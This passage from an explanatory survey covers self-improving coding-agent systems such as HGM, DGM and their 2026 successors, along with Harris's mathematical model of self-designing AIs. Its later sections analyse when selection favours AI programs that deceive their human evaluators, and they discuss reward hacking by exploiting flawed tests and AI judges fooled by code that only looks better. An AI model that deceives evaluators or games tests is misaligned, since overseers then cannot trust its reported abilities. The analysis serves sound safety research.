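HGM beat DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench, so its saving in time is the more convincing result. Part of that saving came from running many tests and edits in parallel rather than from how HGM chooses parents. In a larger run with 8,000 tests, HGM raised its agent's success rate on all 500 SWE-bench tasks from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On related tasks that the search had never used, the same agent improved from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

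### Successors in 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives some further support to HGM's way of choosing parents. It compared HGM with a rule based on the parent's own score, using two models and two benchmarks, with twelve runs in each of the four settings. On tasks kept out of the search, HGM was ahead in all four, by 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points. But the other method used most of its budget on preparatory measurements and then tested only 24 new agents, while HGM tested 144 or 176. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its version of HGM used the records of single agents or of whole clades.

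A newly proposed agent has no track record, so Darzi and colleagues also tried predicting an edit's value from its text and the parent's score before running it. This did slightly better than HGM on average in all four settings, but the lead was sometimes only 0.1 points, and even a lead of 1.9 points was compatible with no real difference.

Testing agents on random tasks adds noise to HGM's records, because an agent that gets easy tasks looks better than it is. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) gives every agent the same 50 tasks instead. Since those tests are slow, a language model first compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents, and these comparisons help determine which agents become parents. With the same coding model as HGM, the system reached 31.1 percent on Polyglot in 224 processor hours, compared with 30.5 percent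 in 347 hours for HGM.

The system described in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents but gives the agent more information when it edits itself. DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from two lines. With 200 tests and 24 edits each, HGM raised performance on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to 77.9 percent, and the new system raised it to 93.2 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

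Two other successors make more of the system editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) questions DGM's assumption that an agent needs the same skills to solve the benchmark tasks and to modify itself. It combines the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies agents in one program, so an agent can also change how it modifies itself.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. In one experiment, AI code reviewers evolved alongside the coding agents whose work they judged. A new reviewer could replace the old one only if it did better on a fixed set of patches with known verdicts. After a replacement, the system erased all scores that depended on the old reviewer. The resulting coder solved 82.1 percent of unseen tasks in DeepSWE, a newer software benchmark, compared with 75.0 percent when the evaluators stayed fixed.

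### Harris's tree of programs

These experiments run for tens or hundreds of edits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what would happen in a simplified world if AI systems went on designing their successors indefinitely. In this world, programs design other programs, and a program's fitness is how much computing power people give its descendants.

In biology, random mutations are small and a later mutation can roughly undo them, so theorists often picture a population moving over a landscape. Harris instead uses an infinite tree of programs in which no program ever recurs. Each program determines the probabilities of its possible successors, but people control fitness.

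Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The population starts with one copy of each program.

| Round | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 1.84 |

B's line leads after two rounds, although A had the higher fitness. To describe such outcomes, Harris defines a program's lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the size of its line after s rounds, the exponent is

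g = lim Z(s)^(1/s)

as s goes to infinity. This is the line's long-run average growth factor per round. A's line stays at 3, and the sth root of 3 approaches 1, so its exponent is 1. B's exponent is 2. The limit may not exist if a line alternates between ever longer good and bad periods, so Harris also defines an upper and a lower exponent.

A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. Lines with a lower exponent than the whole population shrink to a negligible share of it. In one of Harris's examples, a program of fitness 1 has two equally likely kinds of successor, with fitness 1.5 or 0.5. The next step raises or lowers fitness by 0.25, the one after by 0.125, and so on. Only the line that improves at every step has an exponent of 2, the same as the population's. A program that goes up to 1.5 and then down to 1.25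 is still fitter than the original, but its exponent is 1.5, so its line eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

HGM's clade record also includes more than the individual agent, but it covers past tests, whereas the exponent describes unlimited future growth. An agent whose children have done well so far may still lead to a dead end.

### Why fitness need not rise

Under the Price equation, if copying is exact, average fitness rises each round by the variance of fitness divided by its average. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Self-design adds the transmission term, which can easily outweigh selection.

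In the first round of the example, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so selection adds 0.1. But A's successors make up three fifths of the next population and each has lost two points of fitness, so transmission subtracts 1.2 and the average falls by 1.1. It then climbs towards 2, but never returns to 2.5. Harris gives a simpler case, a single line of programs in which each is less fit than the one before. There are no alternatives to select among, so fitness can fall to zero.

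A condition Harris calls η-locking prevents this. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that reachable programs attain or come arbitrarily close to, and almost the whole population ends up near that value.

Suppose a tenth of A's successors are locked copies. Their number is 0.3 after the first round and then triples each round. They overtake B's line in the sixth round, at 72.9 against 64, and average fitness then approaches 3. If only one successor in a thousand is a locked copy, they overtake it in the 18th round. These sizes are averages over many repetitions. In a small population, A's only locked copy could disappear by chance.

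Giving each program some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself isn't enough, because that successor's own descendants may be worse. This weaker condition guarantees only that long-run growth, measured as a geometric mean, is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. With η at 0.1 and a maximum fitness of 3, this lower bound is 0.3.

DGM's archive works a little like locking, because it keeps working agents unchanged and lets the search return to them. This fits the poor results of the version without an archive. But DGM's archived agents don't multiply, whereas Harris's locked copies eventually take over the population. His theorem therefore describes a process that ends almost entirely in copying, even if a few unlocked programs keep designing something new. It also requires each program's fitness to stay constant. If people keep raising their standards, a locked copy that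 did well last year may do badly now.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris then gives every program two properties, its real usefulness and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it. Total fitness is the sum of what each contributes:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the contribution to fitness from usefulness, or capability, and f_D is the contribution from deception. A deceptive program is just as likely as an honest one to design a useful successor, and a useful program is just as likely as a less useful one to design a deceptive successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions then approach their highest reachable values.

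Suppose usefulness can contribute up to 4 to a program's total and deception up to 1. Because the two vary independently, a program can reach a total of 5, and locking drives the average total towards 5. If deception contributed only 0.5 on average, the average total could not exceed 4.5. The average can therefore approach 5 only if both contributions approach their limits.

This result is milder in one respect because it treats usefulness and deception as independent, so deception never reduces usefulness. Suppose instead that the two compete for effort, and a program can have a usefulness of 4 with no deception or a usefulness of 3.5 with a deception of 1. Selection then prefers the deceptive program, by 4.5 to 4, and users lose half a point of usefulness. If the same deception lowered usefulness by 1.5 points, the honest program would win by 4 to 3.5. The opposite link is also plausible,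 since the skills that make a program useful may make it better at deceiving.

Some indirect evidence counts against independence. In the coding experiments by Iacob and colleagues, 83 percent of accepted edits on one benchmark and 90 percent on the other changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared. Neither role involved deception, so this is only an analogy. But if one edit often changes two abilities, the chances of improving each are not independent.

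The assumption that the contributions add up matters less. If more of either property always increases fitness and the two vary independently, the fittest program still has the most of both, even if the contributions multiply. The result does depend on extra deception always increasing fitness. If evaluators delete any program they catch, and bolder deception is easier to catch, selection favours deception only up to the point where the added risk of discovery outweighs the added benefit. If the score is capped at 10, a program that honestly scores 10 gains nothing by deceiving, so selection stops favouring deception once such programs exist.

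Harris's tree also excludes recombination, so two lines can't merge or share code. Real systems already exchange ideas between lines. Liu and colleagues' agents can study another line's attempt at a task and adapt what worked to their own code, without copying the other agent's files. Removing this option lowered performance on Polyglot from 93.2 to 74.6 percent. In Fu and colleagues' system, Group-Evolving Agents, a group of agents from different branches takes part in the same self-improvement step.

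Such exchange weakens the case for using lineage exponents, because a program can affect the future through agents that aren't its descendants. It also reduces hitchhiking, since a good tool can spread without the useless code around it, but a deceptive trick can spread the same way. If one line develops the most useful tools and another the most effective deception, recombination can put them together. Allowing exchange may therefore make Harris's conclusion about deception more likely to hold.

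### Selecting on objective tests

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. The term f_D would then disappear, because impressing people would no longer bring a program more descendants. He grants that this would not end reward hacking, in which a program exploits flaws in the test. He claims only that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

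The proposal would bring a real but limited gain. DGM and HGM already select on benchmark results, and a program that exploits a flawed test still gives its designers a false impression of its abilities. The proposal also covers only the choice of which programs reproduce. If people still choose which agent to release at the end, they can favour one that makes a good impression, although that agent won't pass the trait on unless the next search starts from it.

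Many tasks also lack an objective test. Iacob and colleagues bred AI agents that write scientific papers and used evolving AI reviewers to judge the papers. They checked the reviewers against past human decisions to accept or reject papers, so the process still relied partly on human judgement. They also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with papers by humans and by AI. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5 percent of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8 percent of the baseline's, so part of the gain could come from writing that appeals to AI judges.

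Cost is another reason to reintroduce judgement. In Fu and colleagues' system, testing one agent on 50 tasks costs about 6 dollars, while comparing its code with that of ten others costs about 44 cents. The judge isn't given the agents' task results, so code that only looks better can gain descendants before its test results arrive. Harris's argument about deceiving people would also apply to such a judge, although later test results can correct some of its mistakes.

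Even an objective test with no obvious flaw measures only the tasks it contains. When Liu and colleagues ran HGM on Polyglot, its agent gained 27 percentage points on that benchmark, but its average success rate on two other software benchmarks went from 29.2 to 28.3 percent. Nothing suggests that this agent cheated. Liu and colleagues' own system, by contrast, improved on both of the other benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average.
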